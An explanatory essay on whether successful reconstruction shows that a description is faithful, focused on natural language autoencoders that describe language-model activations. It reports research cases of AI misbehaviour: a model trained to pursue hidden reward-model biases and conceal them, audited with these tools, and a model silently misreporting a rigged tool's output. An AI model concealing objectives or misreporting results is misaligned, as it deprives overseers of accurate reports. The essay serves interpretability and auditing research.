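# Does successful reconstruction from a description prove that the description is faithful?

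## What a round-trip test measures

A round-trip test checks a description by rebuilding the original from it. One person or program writes the description, another works from the description alone, and a close match between the rebuilt version and the original counts in the description's favour. The best-known use is in translation, where people who cannot read a foreign language run a sentence through a translation program and back again to judge whether to trust the program. Image-conversion systems such as CycleGAN train on the same principle, and programmers have applied it to written summaries of code. Since 2026, researchers have also applied it to English descriptions of language models' internal states, produced by systems called natural language autoencoders.

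Translation illustrates all the parts of a round-trip test. Aiken and Park (2010), in *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation*, used Google Translate to translate "How are you?" into German, which gave "Wie geht es dir?", and then back into English, which gave "How are you?" again. The original English question is the *source*, and the German sentence is the *description*. Google Translate is the *describer* when it translates into German and the *reader* when it translates back, because it then has only the German to work from.

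The last part is the *score*, the rule for comparing the two English sentences, and the choice of rule can greatly affect the result. Aiken and Park's "Where is the store?" came back from Dutch as "Where is the shop?" A rule requiring identical wording would mark this as an error, but a person would not. Rules can also be too lenient. In *Round-Trip Translation*, Somers (2005) describes a sentence about an acquittal in Russia that was translated into German and came back as nonsense beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us". BLEU, a standard measure that counts the words and phrases two texts share, still rates the match at 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

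### Autoencoders, activations and the score

In machine learning, the round trip is usually an autoencoder, which Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe as a network trained to make its output match its input. An encoder converts the input into an internal code, a decoder converts the code back, and training adjusts both to reduce the difference between input and output. A code as large as the input would let the network copy it, so designers restrict the code, traditionally by making it smaller, so that the network has to find a concise description. That description is normally a row of numbers that means nothing to a person, but a natural language autoencoder uses ordinary text instead.

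The source in that case is an *activation*. A language model turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers before it produces words again. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the company's version of the method, calls these intermediate lists "activations". One activation is the list at one layer of the model (one stage in its sequence of calculations) and at one word position. Because an activation is a list of numbers, we can measure how far an attempted copy is from the original by subtracting the copy from it number by number, squaring the differences and adding them up.

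On its own a squared error is hard to interpret, since nobody knows in advance whether 0.3 is a lot. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, therefore report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the average activation)

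Suppose four activations each lie at a squared distance of 1 from their common average, and a reader rebuilds them from their descriptions with squared errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The average error is 0.3 and the baseline, the average squared distance from the common average, is 1, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.3/1 = 0.7. Perfect recovery would give 1, ignoring the descriptions and always answering with the average activation would give 0, and doing worse than that would give a negative score. The FVE also depends on how spread out the activations are. If they were closer together, with a baseline of 0.4, the same error of 0.3 would give an FVE of only 0.25. An overall FVE can also hide large differences between individual cases, since in the first example one activation scores 0.9 and another 0.5.

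Šekrst and Geld point out that FVE compares lists of numbers and that no claim enters the formula. An FVE of 0.7 therefore does not mean that 70% of the sentences in the descriptions are true. Scores for picking the right activation out of a set of candidates don't measure the truth of the descriptions either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts that in a similar system, which Chalnev developed independently of Anthropic, the descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not as a sign that the descriptions were good.

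### Sufficient, faithful, informative

A description is *sufficient* for a given reader if that reader can rebuild the source from it. It is *faithful* if its statements, taken in their ordinary meaning, are true of the source. A description can meet both conditions without stating what the source does. Suppose a garage stocks a rubber ring that keeps oil off the brakes. The label "Part 4471-B" is true and is sufficient for a clerk who has the catalogue, though for nobody else, and it doesn't state what the ring does. "A rubber ring" is also true, but it isn't enough to find the right ring in the storeroom. "Part 4471-B, for the steering column" is sufficient for a clerk who looks up the number, but it is unfaithful because the ring is not for the steering column.

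Writers on language models use "faithful" in different ways. Šekrst and Geld call an explanation faithful when it correctly identifies the role a state plays in producing the output. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, judges each claim separately by whether it is true of the activation and whether the reconstruction depends on it. Dingeto expressly leaves aside what the model goes on to compute, so a description could meet this standard without meeting Šekrst and Geld's.

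The disagreement is partly about what the description is supposed to describe, which for a language model could be at least three things. Suppose a model has just processed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and must supply a rhyme. "The text is the opening of a couplet about a carrot" describes the input text. "The activation at the line break holds the word 'rabbit'" describes the model's internal state. "The model will end the next line on 'rabbit' because of what it holds there" describes the model's processing. The third claim could be false even if the first two are true, because a model may hold a word without using it.

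A description can also be accurate about the model's state when the input doesn't support it. This seems to have happened in a case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations portrayed the user as a native Russian speaker. The messages gave no solid evidence for this, but it was apparently what the model had represented, and it led the researchers to faulty training data. The three kinds of claim also differ in how easy they are to check. Anyone with the transcript can catch an invented detail about the text, but Anthropic concedes that errors about the model's reasoning are harder to verify.

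### Four words for the weather

In a toy case, we can count exactly how many possibilities a perfect score leaves open. The weather each morning is sun, rain, snow or fog. The describer sees the weather and writes "sunny", "rainy", "snowy" or "foggy", always using the same word for the same weather and never using one word for two kinds of weather. The reader, who can't see outside, gets the word and draws the weather.

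There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the states with the words. In one of them, the describer writes "rainy" for sun, "snowy" for rain, "foggy" for snow and "sunny" for fog. A reader who has learned this pairing will draw a sun when given "rainy" and will be right every day. The same is true for readers who have learned any of the other 23 pairings, so all 24 are sufficient and get a perfect score on the round-trip test.

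Only one of the 24 pairings is English. In six others, exactly two words are right, because there are six ways to choose which two words swap states. In eight, exactly one word is right, because any of the four can keep its state while the other three rotate theirs in either direction. No pairing has exactly three words right, because the only state left for the fourth word would be its own. That leaves 24 − 1 − 6 − 8 = 9 pairings in which every word is wrong.

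A different reader, who has never met this describer and knows only English, would draw rain on reading "rainy", whatever the describer was looking at.

| Words that are right | Number of pairings | States rebuilt by a reader who knows the pairing | States rebuilt by a reader who knows only English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
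| 0 | 9 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The new reader's score is the number of true words, and the wrong drawings show which words are false. Averaged over all 24 pairings, the English reader gets one state in four right, the same as chance.

Nothing in the score pushes a describer and a reader who practise together towards English. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Lewis analysed a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Some other regularity would have served, but nobody has reason to abandon the existing one while everyone else keeps to it. The weather pairings fit this analysis well. If the pair has settled on a wrong pairing and the describer alone switches to the honest word "sunny" for sun, the reader, still using the old pairing, draws fog, and the pair loses points. Whether they end up with English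 therefore depends on where they started, or on some pressure from outside the score.

The English reader's verdict is reliable only to the extent that the reader is independent. Someone who learns the true weather after each drawing will pick up the pairing within days and score full marks, even though the words are wrong. So it matters whether the reader is *co-trained*, meaning trained together with the describer, or *independent*, meaning never trained on this describer's output. Dingeto measures the difference by subtracting the independent reader's score from the co-trained reader's. The gap is as large as it can be for the nine wholly false pairings and zero for English. The independent reader does have to know the describer's language, because an honest describer writing in Finnish would fail badly with a reader who knows only English.

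### Why a failure is ambiguous too

A poor score does not necessarily mean a poor description. Somers used an online program to translate "Select this link to look at our home page" into Italian. The Italian was quite acceptable, apart from a possible gender error, but the translation back into English began "Selections this connection". Someone who knew no Italian would have blamed the Italian, although the damage occurred in the translation back. In other cases, the description or both steps may be at fault, and a small error in the description can become a large one in the reconstruction.

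A length limit can also make reconstruction fail, even when the description is accurate. Suppose the weather describer can send only "something is falling from the sky" or "nothing is falling from the sky". Every message it sends is true, but the reader still has to guess between rain and snow, or between sun and fog. If all four states are equally common, the reader will be right at most half the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep their descriptions under 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), so an activation that holds more information than fits in that space will be reconstructed incompletely, however accurate the text is. They also raise the possibility that some of what an activation holds cannot be put into words.

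A single low score doesn't show which part of the test failed, but changing one part at a time can narrow it down. If a better reader rebuilds the source from the same description, the problem was the first reader. If the score recovers when the describer is allowed to write more, the problem was the length limit.

### How to pass without being faithful

A bad description can get a perfect score in more than one way, and an example from Somers combines two. A program translated "tit for tat" into "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless in Portuguese, and then back into "tit for tat". The original phrase came back intact because the program translated word by word and left "tat" unchanged.

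The nonsense Portuguese worked as a *hidden encoding*, because the reader recovered from it something that was not part of its ordinary meaning. The shuffled weather words do the same. Šekrst and Geld imagine the extreme case, a text of gibberish in which every word is a private code for some direction in activation space. This text would pass the round-trip test, but no human could read it. Milder versions are harder to notice because they look like normal prose.

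The stray "tat" is a case of *copying*. When the description is of a language model's activation, the describer can reproduce the passage the model was processing, and a reader that is also a language model can process that passage and arrive at much the same activation. Such a description may be accurate about the input text, but it doesn't tell people how the model interpreted that text, which is what they wanted to know. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion and describes it as the usual objection to methods that put activations into words, because a describer can rewrite the nearby text without using the activation.

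*Guesswork* can come from the reader or the describer. In a town where the sun shines on nineteen days out of twenty, a reader who ignores the description and always draws a sun is right 95% of the time. The baseline in the FVE formula removes this crudest form of guessing, since always guessing the average scores 0, but it does not remove better-informed guesses, such as those of a reader who knows it is January. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the part of their system that writes the text could infer more than the activation encodes and describe structure that is not there. Some of the describer's guesses will happen to be true, but that does not make them easier to detect.

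Finally, *a description can score well even if it adds false details to true ones*. If the describer writes "rainy, and the mayor has cancelled the parade", the reader draws rain and the score is perfect, even if there was no parade. Dingeto attributes this gap to the objective itself, which treats any two versions of a claim as equal if they lead to the same reconstruction. Fluent, specific false additions like this are called confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found one in a description of a passage about Korean historical records. The description had the subject right, but it also named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned.

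## The view that a good reconstruction supports the description

People who use reconstruction to test descriptions mostly accept that a describer and a reader could score perfectly while using words with swapped meanings. They argue that a well-designed test makes this unlikely. If the message has to be short, the describer and the reader already share a language, and something keeps the describer close to normal usage, then the easiest way to convey information is to say what is there. A private code would work just as well once it existed, but the pair would have to develop it first, while they can use plain English from the start.

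### Four premises and what each one excludes

The argument begins with the fact that nobody can rebuild a source from a description that has nothing to do with it. Information theory makes this exact. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) relies on a 2003 result by Barber and Agakov, in which a reader's success sets a minimum for the information in the description:

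information in the description ≥ uncertainty before reading − average surprise after reading

If the four kinds of weather in the earlier example are equally common, someone who hasn't seen the description needs two yes-or-no questions to find out the weather, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. If a reader who sees the word always gives the true weather a probability of 90%, the remaining surprise is log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, and the word must carry at least 1.85 bits. If the reader gives every kind of weather 25% whatever the word, the surprise is 2 bits and the minimum falls to zero. A reader who interprets the word badly can therefore make us underestimate how much information it carries, but the minimum never exceeds the true amount.

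A good score therefore rules out empty descriptions, such as a horoscope that would fit any source, but it doesn't rule out any of the 24 weather pairings, which all carry the full 2 bits. *Understanding Confabulation* also warns that a reward of this kind may still favour wording that the source text doesn't support.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the length limit stops their system from copying out its whole input, because they train it on activations from passages longer than the 500 tokens it may write. A limit also forces a choice about what to include. If the weather describer may send only one word, it will send "rainy" and leave out the mayor's parade. But a short description can still copy part of the input, and a length limit on its own can even encourage codes. When telegraph companies charged by the word, merchants bought code books in which a single odd word stood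 for a whole sentence.

The argument also needs a shared language, because a code works only if both the describer and the reader use it. If both start with English, the reader can interpret the descriptions immediately. A code would have to develop during training, and every misunderstanding along the way would lower the score. In the weather example, the pair lost points when the describer alone abandoned a pairing that the reader still used. That penalty can preserve a wrong pairing, but it preserves the right one equally well if the pair starts with it.

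English also lets people combine words to describe things they have never described before. Two English speakers can understand "Hail until noon, then fog" without agreeing on anything new. A language model produces an enormous variety of activations, and a pair that used a list of private signals would have to work out a signal for each. But a code that consistently swapped English words for one another would combine just as well, so this argument mostly rules out unsystematic codes.

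A shared starting language can't exclude slow drift. The describer uses a word slightly oddly, the reader learns from the result and adjusts, and after thousands of such steps neither of them is using English. The remedy is a penalty for departing from the describer's original usage. Engineers normally use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which, as Šekrst and Geld explain, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

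drift = sum over all words of (new probability) × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

Suppose that at the start, on a sunny morning, the describer writes "sunny" with a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three words with a probability of 0.01. If it now always writes "sunny", it has drifted by ln(1/0.97), or 0.03. If it now always writes "foggy", it has drifted by ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, about 150 times as much. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives the drift a weight of 0.01 in training, which would make the penalty 0.046 for "foggy" and 0.0003 for "sunny". If both words let the reader rebuild the weather equally well, training favors "sunny". If using "foggy" as a code for sunny weather raised the reconstruction reward by more than about 0.046, training would favor the code. The penalty discourages private codes without ruling them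 out, and it favors the describer's original usage whether that usage was good or bad.

None of this does much to rule out small false details that sit beside true ones. The invented chronicle in the description of the Korean passage took up a few words and read as normal English. Defenders of the test can reply that such details waste space, but that matters only when space is short.

### Reconstruction as the definition of a good description

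Some software researchers go further and define good documentation by reconstruction. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) counts a function's documentation as equivalent to its code if a given language model can generate the body of the function from the documentation and the whole surrounding source file. Equivalence is always relative to a particular model and context, much as "Part 4471-B" was sufficient only for a clerk with the catalogue.

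Code suits the test well because people can run it. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024) notes that BLEU, which measures word overlap, misses what a program does, and that researchers have moved towards running generated code against test cases. Test cases are a better measure than resemblance because two programs that share almost no lines can both pass. But test cases check only part of a program's behaviour, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing.

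EleutherAI, a research group, has described a similar ideal for neural networks. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of active components, which people or models then label in English. If all the labels were good enough, a language model could use them to predict how active each component would be. Researchers could put the predicted activations back into the network, and it would behave almost exactly as before. In the limit, they could rewrite the whole network in terms that people understand. The ideal is a long way off, since sparse autoencoders themselves don't reconstruct activations perfectly.

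### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders apply the general argument to large language models. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design, the "Consistency Lens", in 2023, and Kit Fraser-Taliente later invented Anthropic's method as a member of the company's fellows programme. Other researchers had trained language models to answer questions about activations, but only where they already knew the answers, for example from an instruction in the prompt. Nobody knows the correct description of most activations, which was a difficulty for all three researchers. Anthropic therefore counts a description as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

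The system uses three copies of one language model. The target model is the one under study, and training leaves it unchanged. The *verbalizer* acts as the describer, and the *reconstructor* acts as the reader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the verbalizer a fixed instruction to describe an activation, and they insert the activation itself into the instruction in place of the numbers for one word. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. It picks its words partly at random, so it can describe the same activation differently each time.

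The reconstructor is a copy of the model, cut off at the layer the activation came from, which is two-thirds of the way through in the researchers' three main systems. It receives the description inside a short prompt and processes the words much as the target model would. It then multiplies its last internal state by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector to produce an estimate of the original activation.

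Training tries to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's description of h, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to recover h from z. The double bars and the exponent stand for squared distance, which is also used to compute the FVE. The researchers first scale every activation to the same length, so the system learns to recover only its direction.

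Training was unstable when the researchers started from plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. They therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut passages of text off at random points, record the target model's activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would be "thinking about" there. One passage, about arrests at the Korean court in 1519, stops partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", and Claude's list includes the need to finish the dynasty's name. The verbalizer learns to produce such lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the lists. Claude is given the text but not the activation, so its lists are guesses about what the model represents, and the researchers concede that the lists introduce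 unknown biases. After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

The next stage trains the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes its more successful descriptions more likely. In the versions for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from each. Suppose the squared errors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The average is 0.4, so training makes the third description more likely, makes the first less likely and leaves the second roughly unchanged. Training doesn't identify which statement in the first description caused the larger error, or check whether any of its statements were true.

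The reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer, using ordinary regression to predict the correct activations from the verbalizer's descriptions. Within a single step, each is updated as if the other were fixed, but over many steps they adapt to each other. The KL penalty pulls the verbalizer back towards its state after the warm start, and so towards the style of Claude's lists. Claude's short paragraphs with bold headings persist through training.

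Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by roughly the same amount. It reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the systems that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. About half of the final score therefore came from the warm start, when the descriptions imitated Claude's summaries. The rest came when only reconstruction and the penalty guided training, and evidence of faithfulness is needed for this part.

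### Do the descriptions become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set up five tasks in which they could anticipate something an activation should contain, then checked whether the descriptions revealed it. One is a classification task. In another, as Bazzani and Mossing describe it, the model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square always marks the right answer in some transcripts and always marks a wrong one in others, and the description should show which. The descriptions could also reveal user traits that the context implied, such as gender or occupation.

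Scores on the tasks rose over training for all three models (Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6), but some gains were small. On classification, the score for the descriptions of Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%, so the reconstruction training removed only about one error in six. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the activation may not contain the missing information, the test may be noisy, or the information may be hard to put into words.

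The Opus 4.6 system had a lower FVE than the other two throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tasks. The target models differ, so this doesn't refute a link between reconstruction and informativeness. But although descriptions became more informative as the FVE rose within a training run, a higher FVE was a poor guide to which model's descriptions were better.

These tasks also can't show that anyone needs the descriptions, because a capable language model with the original text would probably do well on all five. Bazzani and Mossing (Mossing also worked on the original system) looked for information that a model holds but can't readily report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period when a passage of prose was written, and the native language of a person who wrote an essay in English. The model answered from the document and,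 separately, from descriptions of activations at four to eight points in it. The researchers phrased the questions in 32 ways, and for almost every phrasing the model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document.

This is better evidence than the five tasks, because here reading the text works less well than using the descriptions. The verbalizer worked only from the activations, so the activations must have carried signs of the author's age or language that the model did not use well when asked directly. The descriptions' advantage may not last as models improve, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did from the descriptions.

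Bazzani and Mossing also repeated their tests over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds, as defenders of reconstruction would expect. Reconstruction kept improving after that, but the other results were mixed. The descriptions kept getting better at revealing a secret word that other researchers had trained a model to conceal, but they got worse at revealing the historical period of a text. They also got worse on a test in which Qwen3-8B had to answer mathematics problems without showing any working and the description was supposed to mention a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula.

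Bazzani and Mossing suspect that information more useful for reconstruction displaced information useful to an auditor. If so, the length limit made the descriptions less useful to the people reading them, because a tight limit favors words the reconstructor can use, which may not be the ones an auditor wants.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some evidence that these systems use language systematically. It tested them on word analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to what?", and found compositional structure in how activations map to text. It also found that a system trained for one model works on lightly retrained versions of that model with little loss of FVE. These results count more against unsystematic codes than systematic ones, because an arbitrary list of signals would be unlikely to do well on analogies, while a code that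 consistently swapped one English word for another might.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether learning to reconstruct teaches a general skill of reading activations. They took the Opus 4.6 verbalizer at four points in its training and retrained each version to answer specific questions about activations. All four did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 without this preparation. But further reconstruction training did not reliably help, and the warm-start version sometimes beat later ones. Training the model to reproduce the words just before the activation was simpler and often worked about as well. The warm start clearly helped in this test, but the evidence that the later reinforcement learning helped is weaker.

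### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

The most practical evidence comes from an audit of a model with a hidden objective. Marks and colleagues designed the original experiment, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in two special stages. In the first, the model was trained on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study of *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. In the second, the model was trained to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

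The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the original experiment. It questioned the model, examined its internal states with whatever tools it had, and submitted a report. To win, the report had to establish that the model knew these preferences were a documented flaw in reward models, not just that it had odd habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had calibrated against their own grades for 22 reports.

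In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. This raised the suspicion that the tool was mainly an indirect way to search the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both their sparse autoencoder and their natural language autoencoder on general text that did not include the documents.

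According to Anthropic, auditors with no access to the model's training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read descriptions of its activations across the answer, and found the habit described as a known reward model bias.

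The descriptions raised the win rate for auditors who could search all the training data, but did not help those who could search only the first-stage data, where a query for "reward model" turned up the Oxford documents almost immediately. They also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditors found.

At least a fourfold increase in wins is strong evidence that the descriptions help an auditor, even though most audits still failed. It is weaker evidence that they faithfully describe the activations. The researchers made the verbalizer from a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights held traces of the Oxford documents. When it mentioned the study, that information could have come from the activation or from those weights. Either source would reveal the hidden motive to an auditor, but only the first would support a claim about the activation.

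The effect of changing the layer gives some reason to think that the activation mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a representation of reward-model bias. Systems trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models in general. If the verbalizer had only been reproducing content from the documents, the layer should have made less difference. This evidence is indirect, and an audit using a verbalizer that had never been trained on the documents would be a more direct test.

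### What the makers claim and what they disclaim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that good reconstruction guarantees good descriptions. They report the improvement in informativeness as an observation, and they state that the training objective doesn't require the text to be readable or meaningfully related to the activation. Anthropic uses a bolder tone in its announcement, introducing a method that "does speak for itself", but also warns that the explanations can be wrong.

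Some of their early experiments support this. In runs without the warm start, the text sometimes degenerated into garble while the FVE went up. This is a direct test of the general argument. The objective was the same and reconstruction improved, but without a shared language to start from, honest description was no longer the easiest way to raise the score. Defenders can fairly say that their argument predicted this, since it always included a shared language among its premises. Even so, a rising score isn't enough to show that the descriptions are still in English.

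The researchers also doubt that the warm start and the penalty would keep working indefinitely. They expect that enough further training would probably lead to hidden encodings, although they had not seen this happen and found little sign of it when they reworded the descriptions. They saw verbalizers quote sentences from the input, and they think more training could make this worse too. The quality of the writing declined steadily over training, which did not surprise them because they don't explicitly reward good writing.

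Other limitations restrict how the descriptions can be used. A substantial share of the verbalizer's claims about the text are false, and nobody can trace a claim back to the part of the activation that prompted it. The verbalizer reads one layer at one position, so it can't show how information combines across layers or what algorithm the model follows. It also takes too much compute to run on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

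For these reasons, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring positions, and confirming anything important by another method. They followed this advice when Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's output. The model had a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and the researchers had rigged its calculation tool to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on that earlier result.

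The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers inferred that it had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. They then checked the descriptions' account of the calculation with an attribution graph, a separate technique that estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graph showed that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this early answer influenced the final report more than the tool's result did.

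## The view that reconstruction only identifies its source

In the arithmetic case, the attribution graph provided evidence that the model used its early answer, which a reconstruction score could not do. Šekrst and Geld argue that every reconstruction score has this limit. Rebuilding an internal state requires knowing which state it is, but not what the state does. A description can therefore score well and still be wrong about why the model acted as it did, which is usually what people want to learn from it.

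### Naming a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld imagine a description which says that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part is an *identifying* clause, because it picks out the state from all the possible activations. The second is a *characterising* clause, because it says what the state is for.

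If the identifying clause already gives the reader everything needed for the reconstruction, deleting the characterising clause will not lower the score. Replacing that clause with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating a person's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

Suppose the squared error is 0.30 with the identifying clause alone and 0.28 once the true claim about bad news is added. The claim about social class might raise the error to 0.33, because its ideas have little to do with the activation. But a false claim that the model is apologising for its own mistake uses much the same vocabulary as the true claim, so it might also give 0.28 and receive the same score.

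The example also shows a limit of the argument, because a wildly wrong characterising clause can lower the score. The false claims that don't lower it are mostly those that resemble the truth, and people find these hard to spot too.

A thought experiment shows this without relying on similar wording. Suppose a model softens bad news, and we retrain only the layers after the one under study so that it stops. For any given text, the activations at the studied layer don't change, so the verbalizer writes the same descriptions and the reconstructor, which stops at that layer, gets the same score. But the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news was true before the retraining and is false after it.

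This works only for claims about the model's processing. A claim about what the activation holds stays as true or false as it was, because the activation hasn't changed. Ordinary training also doesn't disconnect a state from its use in this way. Presumably a model holds most of its information because later layers use it, so an accurate account of what a state holds is still some evidence about what the state does.

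Šekrst and Geld connect their distinction to older ideas in philosophy. Gottlob Frege separated the thing an expression picks out from the way the expression presents it. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first helps explain how a model got from Dallas to the state capital, Austin. Saul Kripke added that a description can fix what a term refers to without giving its meaning, as the length of a stick in Paris once fixed "one metre" without explaining what a metre is. Robert Nozick held that people know something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Anyone who trusts a characterising clause because of its score fails this condition, since in the retrained model the clause is false but scores just as well.

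The obvious objection is that editing a description can change what a model does. When a model was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the description of its activation mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. In another case, they edited a description in which even numbers were rewarded so that they were penalised instead, and the model's choices changed too. If the characterising words had no effect on the reconstruction, neither edit should have changed the model's behaviour.

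Šekrst and Geld accept the results but reply that the edited word picks out a different region of activation space, and the reconstructor produces an activation in that region. This shows that the word names a state, but not that the state plays the role the word suggests. The researchers settled that separately, by watching the model's output. A word that led to the same region but misdescribed it would have scored just as well.

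That reply is right about the score, but Šekrst and Geld don't dwell on the evidence from the edits. The researchers chose "mouse" for its English meaning, and the model wrote about a mouse. That result would have been unlikely if the verbalizer and the reconstructor had been using English words as a private code. The edits are therefore evidence against a completely private code, at least for these words, though they can't rule out a misleading account of what a state does.

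### Relabelling the messages

The shuffled weather words are a small case of a general result. Let z be the description that a verbalizer writes for an activation h, and let R(z) be the reader's reconstruction. Now choose any rule π that swaps descriptions one for one, so that no two descriptions end up the same. A new verbalizer writes π(z) wherever the old one wrote z, and a new reader undoes the swap before doing what the old reader did. The new error is

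‖h − R(π⁻¹(π(z)))‖² = ‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the old error. This holds for every activation, so the loss and the FVE stay exactly the same. The rule could exchange "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they occur, or it could turn every description into gibberish. A length limit doesn't help if the rule swaps descriptions of equal length.

The result concerns reconstruction alone, whereas the training of a natural language autoencoder also penalizes drift. The penalty is small, but a pure relabelling brings no improvement to offset it. Training therefore does not favor swapping words around in a pair that starts in English. It favors a departure from English only if the new code carries more information in the same space.

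The penalty does much less to prevent false claims that sound natural. If the verbalizer starts out equally likely to say that a model is softening bad news or apologising for a mistake, then always choosing the false claim produces a drift of ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as always choosing the true one.

Research on images produced a related theorem. Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, asked whether a program that sees only data can discover the separate factors behind them. Imagine pictures of discs whose size and brightness vary independently, each following the same bell curve. A program could describe each disc by its size and brightness. It could equally use two mixtures:

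u = (size + brightness) ÷ √2

v = (size − brightness) ÷ √2

A disc one unit above average in both size and brightness has u = 1.41 and v = 0. Like size and brightness, the mixtures u and v are independent and follow the same bell curve. A decoder can convert them back to size and brightness and draw exactly the same pictures, equally often, so nothing in the pictures shows that size and brightness are the "true" factors.

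Locatello and colleagues proved that the same problem arises whenever there are two or more independent factors that vary continuously, because there are infinitely many ways to mix every factor with every other without changing the data. They concluded that a program can't identify the true factors without assumptions about the data or the model. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out the good ones without labels.

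The theorem doesn't cover natural language autoencoders directly. English sentences are not continuous quantities, so the case for text rests on the swapping argument instead. The theorem also shows only that the data can't guarantee a program will find the right factors, not that it will find the wrong ones. And it applies to learning without helpful assumptions, whereas a natural language autoencoder starts with two models already trained on English, a set of Claude's summaries and a penalty for departing from the style of those summaries. Still, if the descriptions are true, those starting assumptions must be part of the reason, because other descriptions could have allowed equally good reconstruction.

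### Two different games

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, by Kevin Denamganaï, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing what these systems are trained to do with what people later need from them. He borrows two games from research on how artificial agents learn to communicate.

In a *generative* game, a speaker sees one target and sends a message, and a listener tries to rebuild the target from the message. Both try to minimise the average distance between the target and the listener's attempt. Training a natural language autoencoder is a generative game. Each calculation uses only one target activation, so training doesn't require the description to rule out others.

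In a *discriminative* game, the listener receives the message and a set of candidates containing the target and several distractors. It scores how well each candidate fits the message, and the speaker and listener succeed if the target scores highest. Denamganaï treats oversight as such a game, in which the candidates are statements about an activation. A person reads the description and must decide, for example, whether the user was asking about trademark or copyright. The verbalizer isn't given the competing statements, so it can't add the detail needed to choose between them.

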